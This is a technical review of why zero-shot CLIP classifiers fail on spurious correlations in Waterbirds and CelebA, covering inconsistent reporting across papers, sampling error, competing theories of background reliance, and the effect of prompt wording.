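Zhang and Ré report an average accuracy of 93.5% for the linear classifier they trained on Waterbirds, which can't be a plain average over the test pictures. The classifier's worst-group accuracy is 7.9%, and every group holds at least 11.1% of the test pictures, so the plain average could be at most 89.8%. They most likely weighted each group's accuracy by its number of training pictures, as Sagawa and colleagues did.

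That choice alone could produce a difference of this size. The four accuracies that Yang and colleagues published for ResNet-50 average 70.5% when weighted by the test counts and 90.7% when weighted by the training counts.

Setlur and colleagues must also have computed their average using something other than the test counts. Their worst-group accuracy of 59.38% equals 1,339 correct out of 2,255, the size of a landbird group, and no whole number out of 642, the size of a waterbird group, gives that figure. The other three worst-group figures for Waterbirds in the same table also fit a group of 2,255. A landbird group makes up 38.9% of the test pictures, so with 59.38% accuracy on that group, the plain test average could not exceed 84.2%, well below the 92.0% in the paper.

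Setlur and colleagues describe their average in one place as performance "across groups", which could mean that each group counts equally. But the average could then be at most 89.8%, which is lower than the one they report, so equal weights are impossible too. Weighting each group by its share of the training pictures would allow an average of 92.0%, because landbirds on water make up only 3.8% of those pictures.

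Chuang and colleagues appear to combine both conventions in one table. They took the rows for trained classifiers from Zhang and Ré but measured the zero-shot rows themselves, and the next calculation suggests that the zero-shot rows fit the test counts better. If the table does combine conventions, readers can compare its worst-group accuracies but not its gaps.

### A different class preference

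Different ways of averaging cannot explain why the worst-group accuracies differ, because worst-group accuracy does not depend on how the groups are weighted. If Lu's average counts each test picture once, Lu's classifier does worst on waterbirds. Setlur's does worst on landbirds, so the two classifiers seem to err in opposite directions.

A shift in the threshold between the classes could have this effect even if CLIP separated the birds equally well in both papers. The normal-distribution formula from the previous section gives a rough test. The calculation converts the four accuracies of ViT-L/14@336px into distances from the threshold, then moves only the threshold until the worst group matches each paper's figure. The resulting average can be checked against the one that paper reports.

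| Paper | Worst group, matched (%) | Predicted average, test counts (%) | Predicted average, training counts (%) | Published average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 31.9 | 83.6 | 88.1 | 83.7 |
| Chuang and colleagues | 45.3 | 83.5 | 90.3 | 84.4 |
| Setlur and colleagues | 59.4 | 76.9 | 89.7 | 92.0 |

The predictions are within about a point of the published averages for Lu and Chuang with test counts, and within 2.3 points for Setlur with training counts. Reaching Setlur's figure requires moving the threshold 1.1 standard deviations in favour of "waterbird", which is about the size of this model's initial preference for "landbird". So the 59.4% does not necessarily mean that Setlur's version of CLIP recognises waterbirds better or relies less on the background.

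This is a consistency check on three papers, not a measurement. It uses the accuracies of a related model, and other combinations of changes could produce the same totals.

### Prompts or checkpoint?

Prompts are a plausible cause of the shift, because the zero-shot classifier consists entirely of the two text embeddings. Changing "a photo of a" to "This is the image of a" moves both embeddings and can shift the decision threshold relative to the images. Wording can have effects of this size. When Setlur and colleagues added an instruction to ignore the spurious attribute to the CelebA prompt, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.7% to 86.7%. The same kind of change on Waterbirds added only 2.0 points. A later section covers controlled tests of wording.

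The checkpoint could also have caused the difference. OpenCLIP distributes OpenAI's original weights alongside others that volunteers and research groups trained on public data. Several of these share the name ViT-L/14, so "from OpenCLIP" doesn't identify which model was used. Lu's results closely resemble those of OpenAI's ViT-L/14@336px, which suggests but doesn't prove that Lu used OpenAI's weights.

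Setlur's checkpoint is harder to identify. The paper cites both OpenAI's CLIP and DataComp, a project that trained CLIP models on filtered web data. It calls the model L/14 in one section and ViT-L/16 in another, although OpenAI never released a ViT-L/16 CLIP model. Running both pairs of prompts on both candidate checkpoints would distinguish between the two explanations, and would take little computing because it requires no training.

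The source of a difference can remain unclear even when two papers have matching scores elsewhere. For ALIGN on Waterbirds, Adila and colleagues found a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 50.3%, against 47.5% in Lu's paper. The papers probably used the same weights and pictures, because their scores match to within rounding when the prompts also name the background (5.8% and 5.81%). Different class prompts do not easily explain the gap, because the scores for RoboShot, Adila's correction method, also match (41.0% and 41.02%). RoboShot still compares pictures with class prompts after adjusting their embeddings, so a change in those prompts should normally have changed its score too.

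### Different data and a swapped label

Papers can also use different data under the same name. For example, Balasubramanian and colleagues rebuilt Waterbirds without stray birds in the backgrounds. This difference is unlikely to explain the disagreement over ViT-L/14, because none of the papers in the first table describes such a change. The figures from Lu and Setlur also fit the standard group sizes, although they would fit a rebuilt version with the same birds too.

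Setlur and colleagues describe the CelebA task differently from the other papers, with gender as the class and hair colour as the spurious attribute. If that were the task they ran, their worst-group accuracy of 77.7% would not be comparable to Lu's 73.4% or Chuang's 72.8%.

Judging by their results, they most likely ran the usual task and swapped the two attributes only in the description. They report that CLIP predicted the class with an average accuracy of 81.1% and the spurious attribute with 99.2%. The 99.2% is plausible for gender but not for hair colour, on which the fully trained networks of Sagawa and colleagues reached only 94.8%. The 81.1% is also almost identical to Lu's 81.2% for hair colour.

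### Sampling error

A test split is a finite sample, so a group's accuracy would change somewhat if the testers had collected different pictures of the same kind. For an accuracy p measured on n pictures, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Group | Pictures | Accuracy (%) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on one background | 642 | 32 | ±3.6 |
| Landbirds on one background | 2,255 | 59 | ±2.0 |
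| Blond men in CelebA | 180 | 73 | ±6.5 |

Zero-shot classification is deterministic, so sampling error does not explain why two papers report different scores for the same model on the same test split. The 27-point gap between Lu and Setlur must come from something the researchers did differently.

Sampling error matters when a paper claims that one method is better than another. For ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, Lu's correction reaches 78.8% in the worst group, 14.7 points above the best earlier method in their table, which is a far larger gap than chance would produce. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report 83.3% for their own method, another 4.5 points higher. If the two figures came from separate samples of 642 waterbirds, the margin of error for the difference would be about 4.3 points, so the improvement would only just exceed it.

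On CelebA, the same two methods score 84.9% and 84.6% with ViT-L/14. Each score would have a margin of error of 0.7 points even if it came from the largest group, the 9,767 non-blond women, so the 0.3-point difference is little reason to rank one method above the other.

These margins are too wide when both methods classify the same pictures in the same worst group, because many of those pictures are easy or hard for both. What matters then is how often the methods disagree. If b pictures are right only with method A and c only with method B, the difference is clear of chance at the 95% level when roughly

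$$|b-c| > 1.96\sqrt{b+c}$$

Accuracy tables don't contain b and c, so readers need the individual predictions to apply this test. The test doesn't apply if the methods have different worst groups.

In other respects, the simple margins are too narrow. They are calculated as if every picture were independent, but Waterbirds contains many photographs of each species, and a model that mistakes one gull for a landbird may well mistake most gulls. The margin for a new set of species would therefore be wider. Taking the lowest of several group accuracies also biases the result downward, since the lowest figure is often low partly by chance.

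*PRISM* (2025), which trains a small correction for CLIP's embeddings, averages three runs with different random seeds. This reduces the effect of chance in training, but it doesn't measure how much the score depends on the choice of test pictures, because every run uses the same ones.

### Copying errors

Some differences appear only when one paper reproduces another's results. The clearest case is RoboShot with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the inconsistent row mentioned in the previous section.

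| RoboShot, ResNet-50, Waterbirds (%) | Worst group | Average | Printed gap | Average minus worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 26.61 | 69.06 | 42.45 | 42.45 |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 69.60 | 96.05 | 42.45 | 26.45 |

The error reverses the conclusion about whether RoboShot helps ResNet-50. A score of 26.61% is below the zero-shot baseline of 35.36%, while 69.60% is nearly double the baseline and higher than the score of every earlier method in the table.

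Two other ResNet-50 rows show the same pattern. Lu's 39.09% for the Ideal words method becomes 39.90%, and Lu's 64.80% for Chuang's method becomes 60.84%. In both rows, the printed gap still fits Lu's number, and the changed figure looks like a transposition because it has the same digits in a different order. Transposition alone cannot explain the RoboShot row, where the digits differ. Converting a PDF to text can also garble digits, so finding where a slip occurred requires checking the typeset tables.

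Subtracting the worst-group accuracy from the average catches errors of this kind, but not all errors. Chuang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 61.4%, an average of 86.4% and a gap of 25.0 points for their simpler projection method with ResNet-50 on CelebA. They report the same three numbers for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds. Two different models on different datasets are very unlikely to match on all three, so one of the entries is probably a duplicate. The subtraction is correct in both places, so it can't be used to tell which entry is wrong.

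A paper can also copy a score correctly but cite the wrong source. Setlur and colleagues list a method by "Zhang et al." with worst-group accuracies of 86.9% on Waterbirds and 84.6% on CelebA. Those figures, and the average accuracies on both datasets, match the ViT-L/14 results that Chuang and colleagues took from Zhang and Ré. But the reference in Setlur's paper is to work on medical images by a different Zhang, which doesn't include the experiment.

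### What a paper needs to state

The most useful thing papers could add is the accuracy on each of the four groups, with the number of images in each. Readers could then calculate either average, see which group is worst and distinguish a bias toward one class from an effect of the background. Yang and colleagues published all four accuracies, so their results can serve as a reference for the other papers here.

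For its results to be comparable, a paper should also include the exact prompts for both classes, including any templates whose embeddings were averaged. It should give the checkpoint's full name, with the training data and image size, because "CLIP ViT-L/14" covers several models. It should also specify the dataset version, the split and the weighting used for average accuracy, and mark each row copied from elsewhere.

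Papers on correction methods also need to report any extra prompts that describe the spurious attribute. Lu and colleagues tested the method from *PerceptionCLIP* with ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 59.8% when the background prompts were full phrases such as "a photo with a water background", and 23.4% when they were only the name of the background.

If these details are missing, a method's gain over the baseline in the same paper is usually a better guide than its final score. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, Chuang's method reaches 68.8% in the original paper but 58.6% in Lu's, a difference of 10.2 points. Its gains over each paper's own zero-shot baseline, 23.5 and 26.6 points, differ by only 3.1.

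## Why would a model trained on captions rely on the background?

Zero-shot CLIP is not trained on the Waterbirds training split, so its reliance on the background must come from its pretraining on web images and captions, from the prompts, or from both. Lu and colleagues model how a prompt can give the background too much weight. Setlur and colleagues try to derive that weight from the training objective. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues attribute the errors to the shape of the embedding cloud. All three accounts simplify heavily, and published measurements contradict some of their predictions.

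A model trained on captions can learn to use backgrounds that the captions never mention. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) points out that pictures contain features, such as a blue sky, that their captions leave out. Suppose most pictures with captions about ducks show water. CLIP is trained to pick out a picture's own caption from a large batch, and the water helps it do that even if the caption only says "mallard".

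An experiment with edited photographs suggests that CLIP learns such associations. *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2023) removed objects from pictures and used CLIP to find the best-matching captions. For one picture with the food removed, the top caption still mentioned food. These are selected examples, and the editing may have left traces of the object. But the test used ordinary captions, so the wording of class prompts can't explain the result.

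Prompts can also cause errors. *From What to How* (2025), which traces CLIP's predictions to components inside the model, reports more than 220 failure cases on ImageNet classes. Some come from visual correlations or from writing in the picture. Others come from ambiguous words such as "crane" or from compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", and "waterbird" is also a compound noun.

### What does "spurious" mean without a training split?

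Setlur and colleagues call a feature spurious if it correlates with the label in the training data but not in the test data. For a classifier trained on Waterbirds, anyone can check this by counting the images of each bird type on each background. For zero-shot CLIP, the relevant training data are 400 million image-text pairs from the web, which OpenAI has not published, so outsiders cannot do the same count.

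In *SAGE* (2025), a paper on choosing prompts, a model has a "multimodal spurious bias" if it has learned to link a text with a feature that usually accompanied it in the pretraining data, and the link fails on test data where the feature rarely accompanies that text. Waterbirds fits this definition only in part, because half of the waterbirds in its test split still have a water background.

An attribute can be spurious for a trained classifier but not for CLIP, and gender in CelebA may be an example. Without counts from the pretraining data, researchers can only infer a correlation in that data from CLIP's errors, so they can't use it as independent evidence of what caused those errors.

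### A model with two useful coordinates

Lu and colleagues reduce an image embedding to one coordinate for the background, one for the bird, and noise. With a and y coded as before (+1 for water and for waterbirds, −1 for land and for landbirds),

$$h_a\sim N(a,\sigma_a^2),\qquad h_{\text{core}}\sim N(y,\sigma_{\text{core}}^2),\qquad h_{\text{noise}}\sim N(0,I)$$

The two prompts together act as a linear classifier with weights (1, β, 0). It gives the background a weight of 1, the bird a weight of β and the noise no weight, and it predicts "waterbird" if h_a + βh_core is positive. (This β is a weight, not the shift that had the same letter in the earlier analysis of class preference.)

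For a waterbird on water, the mean score is β + 1. For a waterbird on land it is β − 1, because the background pulls the other way. If both variances are 1, the score has a standard deviation of √(1 + β²), so

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{aligned}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta+1}{\sqrt{1+\beta^2}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{conflicting}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta-1}{\sqrt{1+\beta^2}}\right)$$

Landbirds give the same two values by symmetry.

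| Weight of the bird | Aligned groups (%) | Conflicting groups (%) | Average, 95% aligned (%) | Average, 50% aligned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 91.0 | 67.3 | 89.8 | 79.1 |
| β = 1 | 92.1 | 50.0 | 90.0 | 71.1 |
| β = 0.5 | 91.0 | 32.7 | 88.1 | 61.9 |
| Background ignored | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

When β falls from 2 to 0.5, accuracy in the conflicting groups drops by about 35 points, but average accuracy drops by less than two points in a collection where 95% of the pictures are aligned.

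The last row shows why a model might use the background. Ignoring the background gives the best worst-group accuracy in the table but the lowest average accuracy on the correlated collection. That average is highest at a β of about 1.3, where accuracy on the conflicting groups is only 57%. If web pictures are correlated in a similar way, a model that does well on them will use the background.

### What sets the weight?

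For a fixed image encoder, the prompts determine β because their embeddings are the classifier's weights. If the embedding of "waterbird" contains some of the meaning of "water", and the embedding of "landbird" contains some of the meaning of "land", the difference between the two embeddings will point partly along the background coordinate.

The encoders matter too. In this model, β equals the effect of the bird divided by the effect of the background. The accuracies that Yang and colleagues published give rough estimates of β of about 1.1 for CLIP's ResNet-50 and about 2 for ViT-L/14@336px, even though both were tested with the same templates.

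Lu and colleagues' measurements give some support to the assumption that the background coordinate doesn't depend on the bird. They projected image embeddings onto the text direction for a background and compared waterbirds with landbirds on that background. The means did not differ significantly for either Vision Transformer (p = 0.78 for the base model and 0.40 for the large one), though this doesn't prove they are equal.

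The model leaves out class preference. It also takes β as given, so it describes the consequences of relying on the background but doesn't explain why CLIP relies on it.

### Deriving the weight from contrastive training

Setlur and colleagues try to explain the reliance on the background by exactly solving a simplified version of CLIP's training problem. In their pretraining data, the class y and the background c are each +1 or −1, and they agree with probability p. Each image has a bird coordinate, which equals y plus Gaussian noise of variance σ_r², and a background coordinate, which equals c with no noise. Its other coordinates are pure noise.

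There are four equally common captions. In terms of Waterbirds, they are "waterbird", "landbird", "water" and "land". Each caption names either the bird or the background, never both, and is paired with random pictures that fit it. The image encoder φ and text encoder ω are linear, and training minimises

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\big[\phi(x)^\top\omega(t)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\big(\phi(x)^\top\omega(t)\big)^2\Big]$$

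The first term rewards high similarity between a picture and its own caption, and the second penalises similarity between pictures and captions drawn independently. CLIP's actual loss differs from this one, but it also pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart.

The result follows from how the captions overlap and how noisy the coordinates are:

1. "Waterbird" and "water" share a proportion p of their pictures. If p is 0.95, the two captions describe almost the same set, so the loss favours similar embeddings for them. In Setlur and colleagues' two-dimensional solution they are identical: both captions get the embedding (1, 1), and both "landbird" and "land" get (1, −1).
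2. Pictures with the same caption should lie close together and far from those with other captions. The background coordinate has no noise and forms tighter clusters than the bird coordinate, so the image dimension that separates the two pairs of captions gives more weight to the background. This is what "simplicity bias" amounts to in their analysis.
3. The zero-shot classifier subtracts one class embedding from the other, which leaves (0, 2). Only the second image dimension counts, and it mostly represents the background. The first can mostly represent the bird, but both class embeddings have the same value there, so it cancels.

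The classifier's score is then proportional to

$$\cos\theta\;x_c+\frac{\sin\theta}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_r^2}}\;x_r$$

where x_c is the background coordinate, x_r is the bird coordinate, and the angle θ depends on p and σ_r. The table gives the solution of their equations for p = 0.95.

| Noise in the bird coordinate (σ_r) | Weight of the bird relative to the background | Class accuracy, conflicting groups (%) | Background accuracy, same groups (%) |
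|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 30.8 | 69.2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 15.8 | 84.2 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2.2 | 97.8 |

Class accuracy in the conflicting groups is below 50%, which is worse than random guessing. The class prompts and the background prompts have identical embeddings, so they produce the same classifier. In a conflicting group, that classifier's answer is correct for exactly one of the two tasks, so the two accuracies in each row add up to 100%.

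These results already assume infinitely many pairs, so a shortage of rare examples, which held back the networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained, is not the cause here. Even with unlimited examples of each rare combination, the solution that relies on the background still has the lowest loss. Adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't change that solution, although using different captions might.

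### Does the theory fit CLIP?

The exact match between "waterbird" and "water" depends on the embeddings having only two dimensions. One dimension has the same value for all four captions, so only the other distinguishes them. In Setlur and colleagues' equations, the contrast shared by birds and backgrounds has strength p, and the contrast that separates "waterbird" from "water" has strength 1 − p. At p = 0.95, the contrast between "waterbird" and "water" is 19 times weaker, so a two-dimensional embedding leaves it out. CLIP's embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and could include it.

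Setlur and colleagues write that performance on the worst group declines as p rises, but their formula for θ implies the reverse. With σ_r = 1, the relative weight of the bird rises from 0.31 at p = 0.6 to 0.50 at p = 0.95. Because the embedding is small, its single useful dimension mainly encodes the cleaner coordinate, the background, and the bird gets weight only through its correlation with the background. So the theory, as solved, can't support the claim that stronger correlations in web data produce larger gaps.

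Their measurements rule out identical text embeddings for the CLIP model they tested. On Waterbirds, its class accuracy was 59.4% in the worst group, but its background accuracy was at least 90.6% in every group. If the embeddings were identical, the two accuracies would be equal in a group where bird and background match, and would add up to 100% in a group where they conflict. In the worst group, they differ and add up to at least 150%. If bird and background conflict in that group, CLIP got both right on about half of the group's pictures.

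The bird is also easier to recover from the image embeddings than the theory suggests. Setlur and colleagues conclude that training entangles the bird with the background almost fully, so that no linear classifier could separate them. But a linear classifier they trained on CLIP's fixed embeddings, using group labels to minimise the worst group's loss, reached 93.2% accuracy on that group. The embeddings therefore contain the information, but the ordinary class prompts don't extract it.

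This is compatible with the t-SNE maps of pretrained CLIP embeddings in You et al., where images separate clearly by background but poorly by class. Because t-SNE compresses embeddings to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together, a strong background signal can dominate the map even if another direction separates the bird classes well.

A weaker version of the theory remains plausible. Captions about waterbirds and captions about water go with overlapping sets of pictures, so their embeddings probably share a component that gives the background some weight in the class prompts.

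### The shape of the embedding cloud

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues start from the embedding geometry described in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024). Levi and Gilboa found that image and text embeddings form two separate ellipsoids before CLIP scales them to length 1. The ellipsoids have different centres, both away from the origin, and each is wider in some directions than in others. Levi and Gilboa also defined conformity, a measure of how similar one embedding is to the whole set. According to Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, common concepts have high conformity and lie near the centre, while rare ones lie further out.

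In Waterbirds, this would put waterbirds on water near the centre and waterbirds on land in a sparser outer region. A picture in the outer region can be less similar to its own class's prompt than a common picture from the other class is. Cosine similarity can't correct for this, because it measures only the angle to the prompt, not how widely each group spreads in other directions.

They describe a group with the Kent distribution, which is a counterpart of the normal distribution for points on a sphere and can have oval contours:

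$$\log p(z)=\kappa\,\gamma_1^\top z+\tau\big[(\gamma_2^\top z)^2-(\gamma_3^\top z)^2\big]+\text{constant}$$

Here z is an image embedding, γ₁ is the group's main direction, γ₂ and γ₃ are the long and short axes of the oval, κ measures how tightly the group clusters, and τ measures how elongated it is. If the prompt points along γ₁, cosine similarity captures the first term but not the second.

Suppose two pictures are at the same angle to the prompt, one displaced by r along the long axis and the other by r along the short axis. Their cosine similarities with the prompt are equal, but their log densities differ by 2τr². If τ = 10 and r = 0.3, the first picture is about six times as likely as the second under the group's distribution.

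This proves that cosine similarity can rank pictures differently from their true likelihoods, but not that the errors favour the background, since that depends on the shapes and positions of the actual groups. The assumption that the prompt points along γ₁ is also doubtful, because Levi and Gilboa found that images and texts have different centres.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also illustrate rarity with the proportions in Waterbirds, but the combinations that matter for CLIP are those that were rare on the web.

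Their density measurements support only part of the account. They compared how sparse the region around a picture is within different groups of reference pictures. Landbirds on water lay in a denser region of their own group than of the group of waterbirds on water, so choosing the class with the higher density gives the right answer. Waterbirds on land lay in a sparser region of their own group than of the group of landbirds on water. This fits the idea of a thinly spread group, but choosing by density gives the wrong class for these pictures, which the account uses as its example. A later section covers the correction they built on these densities.

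### Which observations separate the accounts?

The accounts make different predictions for quantities that researchers can measure.

| Measurement | Gaussian model | Contrastive theory | Ellipsoid account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the two conflicting groups | Equal | Equal, below 50% | Lower for the rarer combination |
| Class and background prompts | Can give different answers | Give the same answer | Can give different answers |
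| Rare birds on their usual background | No special difficulty | Not modelled | Harder than common birds |
| More pretraining pairs of the same kind | No prediction | No improvement | No prediction |

The results for conflicting groups don't fit the contrastive theory well. Among the models whose group accuracies appear above, only the CLIP that Ranasinghe and colleagues trained on 12 million pairs falls below 50% in both conflicting groups, at 48.1% and 38.8%. OpenAI's models each score above 50% in at least one. Low accuracy in just one conflicting group is weaker evidence for the theory, because a preference for one class can also cause it.

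Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested two simple transformations of the ellipsoid of embeddings on Waterbirds. Mean-centring moves the centre of the embeddings to the origin. Whitening also rescales them so that they spread equally in every direction.

| Worst group / average on Waterbirds (%) | Unchanged | Mean-centred | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 41.4 / 68.5 | 47.2 / 70.5 | 45.6 / 51.9 |
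| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 31.9 / 83.7 | 53.7 / 75.9 | 47.2 / 52.3 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 35.4 / 80.6 | 45.8 / 70.1 | 51.5 / 53.1 |

Whitening lowered average accuracy to between 52% and 53%, close to guessing. It should have helped most if the overall shape of the embedding cloud caused the errors. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues suggest that whitening removed useful information along with the distortion, and argue that the shapes of individual groups matter more than the overall shape. Whitening can also amplify noise in directions where the embeddings barely vary, so geometry may still contribute to the errors.

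Mean-centring helped all three models, but a bias toward one class explains the improvement at least as well as embeddings lying on an ellipsoid. Subtracting the same vector from every image embedding changes every score by the same amount, which moves the threshold between the classes. Before centring, the worst group for ViT-L/14 and ResNet-50 consisted of waterbirds. Afterwards, their worst-group accuracies were percentages that only a group the size of a landbird group could produce, which suggests that the worst group had changed to landbirds.

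CelebA doesn't fit any of the three accounts well. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues identify dark-haired men as the worst group in their analysis. This group is common, and gender correctly predicts its hair colour, so neither rarity nor a misleading attribute explains why it does worst. A general bias towards predicting "blonde", or the poorly fitting "dark hair" prompt, would explain it better.

Two further experiments would separate the accounts more directly. Researchers could train CLIP models on versions of a public dataset that differ only in how often waterbirds appear on water, to test whether the gap depends on the correlation in the pretraining data. They could also use the species labels that Waterbirds takes from CUB to compare rare and common species on their usual backgrounds. The ellipsoid account predicts lower accuracy for the rare species even on those backgrounds, while the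 Gaussian model does not.

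## How do class names and templates change the result?

Changing the template can raise or lower zero-shot CLIP's worst-group accuracy by more than ten points. Class names could matter more, because "waterbird" and "landbird" contain the names of the backgrounds, but no one has yet tested these two names cleanly.

A rough formula shows what each part of a prompt can do. Suppose the text embedding for template j and class c is a sum of three parts:

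$$u_{j,c}\approx q_j+n_c+r_{j,c}$$

Here q comes from the template, n comes from the class name, and r depends on the combination of the two. With two classes, CLIP's prediction depends only on the difference between the two embeddings:

$$u_{j,1}-u_{j,2}\approx(n_1-n_2)+(r_{j,1}-r_{j,2})$$

The template's own part cancels when classes are compared. If the text encoder simply added the template's meaning to the class name's, "a photo of a ..." and "a tattoo of a ..." would give almost the same classifier, so templates matter mainly through r, the departure from this sum. Whatever the class names contribute stays in the classifier under every template.

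### Names that contain the background

The class names may bring some of the meaning of "water" and "land" into the classifier. A lake would then raise the score for "waterbird" even in a picture with no bird.

To test the effect of class names, researchers would change only the names and keep the template, weights and images the same. Many synonyms for "waterbird" would not help, because "seabird", "shorebird" and "waterfowl" also name a background. Species names avoid this problem, and they fit the labels better because Waterbirds defines its classes by species.

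Ranasinghe and colleagues come closest to such a test. Their modified procedure uses species names, though they may not have applied it to OpenAI's CLIP. Converted as before, their figures for that model give shifts of 2.7 standard deviations for the bird and 0.9 for the background. Yang and colleagues tested ViT-L/14@336px with the usual templates, and the corresponding shifts were 1.7 and 0.9. If species names caused the difference, they made the birds easier to recognise without reducing the effect of the background. This is weak evidence, because the backbones may also differ.

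Species names also work only if the text encoder has learned them. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that CLIP reaches 3% accuracy with scientific class names on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. *Leveraging Habitat Information for Fine-grained Bird Identification* (2023) finds that common bird names give notably higher accuracy than scientific ones.

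A class name can also imply an attribute without stating it. In examples from *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, CLIP tends to label a yellow eggplant as a lemon. "Mallard" may suggest water in the same way, so removing the word "water" might remove only part of the leakage.

Longer descriptions can make the leakage worse. *Leveraging Habitat Information for Fine-grained Bird Identification* added each species' habitat to three sets of bird descriptions, and zero-shot accuracy rose with all three on CUB and on NABirds, another bird dataset. With one set, accuracy was 2.73 points higher than with class names alone. Habitat helps there because most birds in natural photographs appear where they usually live. On Waterbirds, the same text would favour the wrong class in both groups whose background conflicts with the bird type.

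### Naming cars by subtype

UrbanCars has the same problem. Its classes are urban and country cars, and one of its spurious attributes is an urban or country background. A prompt such as "a photo of an urban car" would describe the background as well as the car.

Sarridis and colleagues avoided these labels to keep the spurious attributes out of the prompts. They used the template "a photo of a ... car" with "compact", "sports" and "sedan" for the urban class, and "truck", "jeep" and "pickup" for the country class. These words describe the vehicle, which the classifier should recognise.

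The paper does not report results for "urban" and "country", so the size of the leakage is unknown. Some leakage may remain, because web pictures of pickups probably show farms and dirt roads more often than pictures of sedans do.

### Wording tests with a correction applied

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues systematically varied the background words in their Waterbirds prompts, but not the bird names, and they tested every wording with their correction method, DAT\*, applied. DAT\* compares each test picture with small reference sets, one per group. It uses two background prompts to decide which reference pictures show water and which show land, so the wording affects how well it sorts them.

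Each of three templates was tested with background terms at three levels of detail. The broad terms were "fluid" and "ground", and the plain terms were "water" and "land". The fine terms used the average embedding of five phrases per background: "sea water", "lake water", "river water", "stream water" and "creek water" for water, and "farmland", "forest land", "arable land", "grassland" and "desert land" for land.

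| Worst group, ViT-L/14 with DAT\* (%) | Broad terms | Plain terms | Fine terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo with a ... background" | 67.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| "A photo with a spurious feature, ..." | 67.6 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| The term alone | 68.7 | 82.1 | 80.4 |

The template made little difference. With the plain terms, the first two templates differed by 0.16 points, or one image in a group of 642.

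In the table, replacing the broad terms with the plain ones raises worst-group accuracy by 12 to 13 points. Going from plain to fine terms adds only 0.3 points with two templates and loses 1.7 with the third. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that fine terms consistently raise worst-group accuracy, but these results mainly show the benefit of avoiding vague words, such as "fluid" for a lake.

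Other corrections depend more on the template. With ViT-B/32, RoboShot's worst-group accuracy was 44.4% with single-term background prompts and 54.4% with full phrases. TIE\*, the version of Lu and colleagues' correction that infers the background, scored 56.1% with single terms and 61.2% with full phrases. DAT\* scored 64.5% and 64.0%, respectively.

The effect of wording on DAT\* depends on the backbone. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues averaged five phrases per background, such as "a photo of a lake background", its worst-group accuracy rose from 64.0% to 74.7% with ViT-B/32 but barely changed with ViT-L/14.

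### What is the opposite of blond?

On CelebA, the difficulty is naming the class that contains everyone who isn't blond.

"Non-blond" matches the label exactly, but it includes the word "blond" and depends on the text encoder handling the negation correctly. Captions rarely mention what a picture lacks, so CLIP's training data probably contained few such phrases. "Dark hair" is a more common phrase but doesn't fit everyone in the class. A list of colours covers more people, but the tester has to decide how to combine the prompts.

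Three papers give worst-group accuracies for ViT-B/32 with different wordings:

| Paper | Blond class | Other class | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | "a photo of a celebrity with blonde hair" | "a photo of a celebrity with dark hair" | 78.9 |
| *SAGE*, baseline | "person with blond hair" | "person with dark hair" | 68.9 |
| Sarridis and colleagues | Four shades of blond | Dark, black, brown, red, grey, auburn, brunette, bald | 75.8 |

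The first two papers both use "dark hair", but their scores differ by ten points. The list's score falls between theirs, so it isn't evidence that a list works better. For ResNet-50, the baseline in *SAGE* scores 5.5 points above Lu's, so the shorter wording isn't generally worse either. The papers may also have used different weights, which would account for part of these differences.

With the list, blond men are not the worst group for this backbone, because no number of correct answers on the 180 images of blond men gives the worst-group accuracy of 75.8%.

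Sarridis and colleagues used twice as many prompts for the non-blond class as for the blond class, and they do not specify how they combined them. If a class's score comes from its best-matching prompt, the non-blond class has an advantage because it has more prompts. Averaging the prompts removes that advantage, but red and grey hair then have little influence on the score compared with the darker colours.

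### One vector for a varied class

The same choice arises for any class whose members look different from one another. *Embracing Diversity* (Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIP correctly labels 97.3% of typical pears but 45.2% of peeled pears and 30.3% of puréed ones. It correctly labels 84.5% of typical foxes but 52.0% of Arctic foxes.

They attribute this to using one text embedding per class. Each embedding has to represent every member of its class, and with two classes the boundary between them is flat. An Arctic fox can look more like a typical wolf than a typical fox, so its embedding falls on the wrong side of the boundary. Adding more descriptions doesn't help much if the tester averages them, because the average still resembles a typical fox.

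Moayeri and colleagues keep the descriptions separate instead. A language model, Vicuna-13B, lists attributes for each class, including its kinds, its possible states and the objects and backgrounds that often appear with it. Other attributes, such as the country or income level where someone took the picture, apply to all classes. CLIP embeds each combination of class and attribute, and the score for class c is the average of its k closest matches:

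$$S_c(v)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in \text{top-}k} v\cdot u_{c,i}$$

The method uses k = 16, so a puréed pear can score highly for "pear" even if it matches only a few of the descriptions. The table shows results for CLIP's ViT-B/16. A subgroup is a set of pictures that share a class and an attribute.

| Accuracy (%) | All pictures, one vector | All pictures, top 16 | Worst fifth of subgroups, one vector | Worst fifth of subgroups, top 16 |
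|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with subclasses (four datasets) | 78.2 | 79.5 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Objects in different states | 66.7 | 67.9 | 21.7 | 23.6 |
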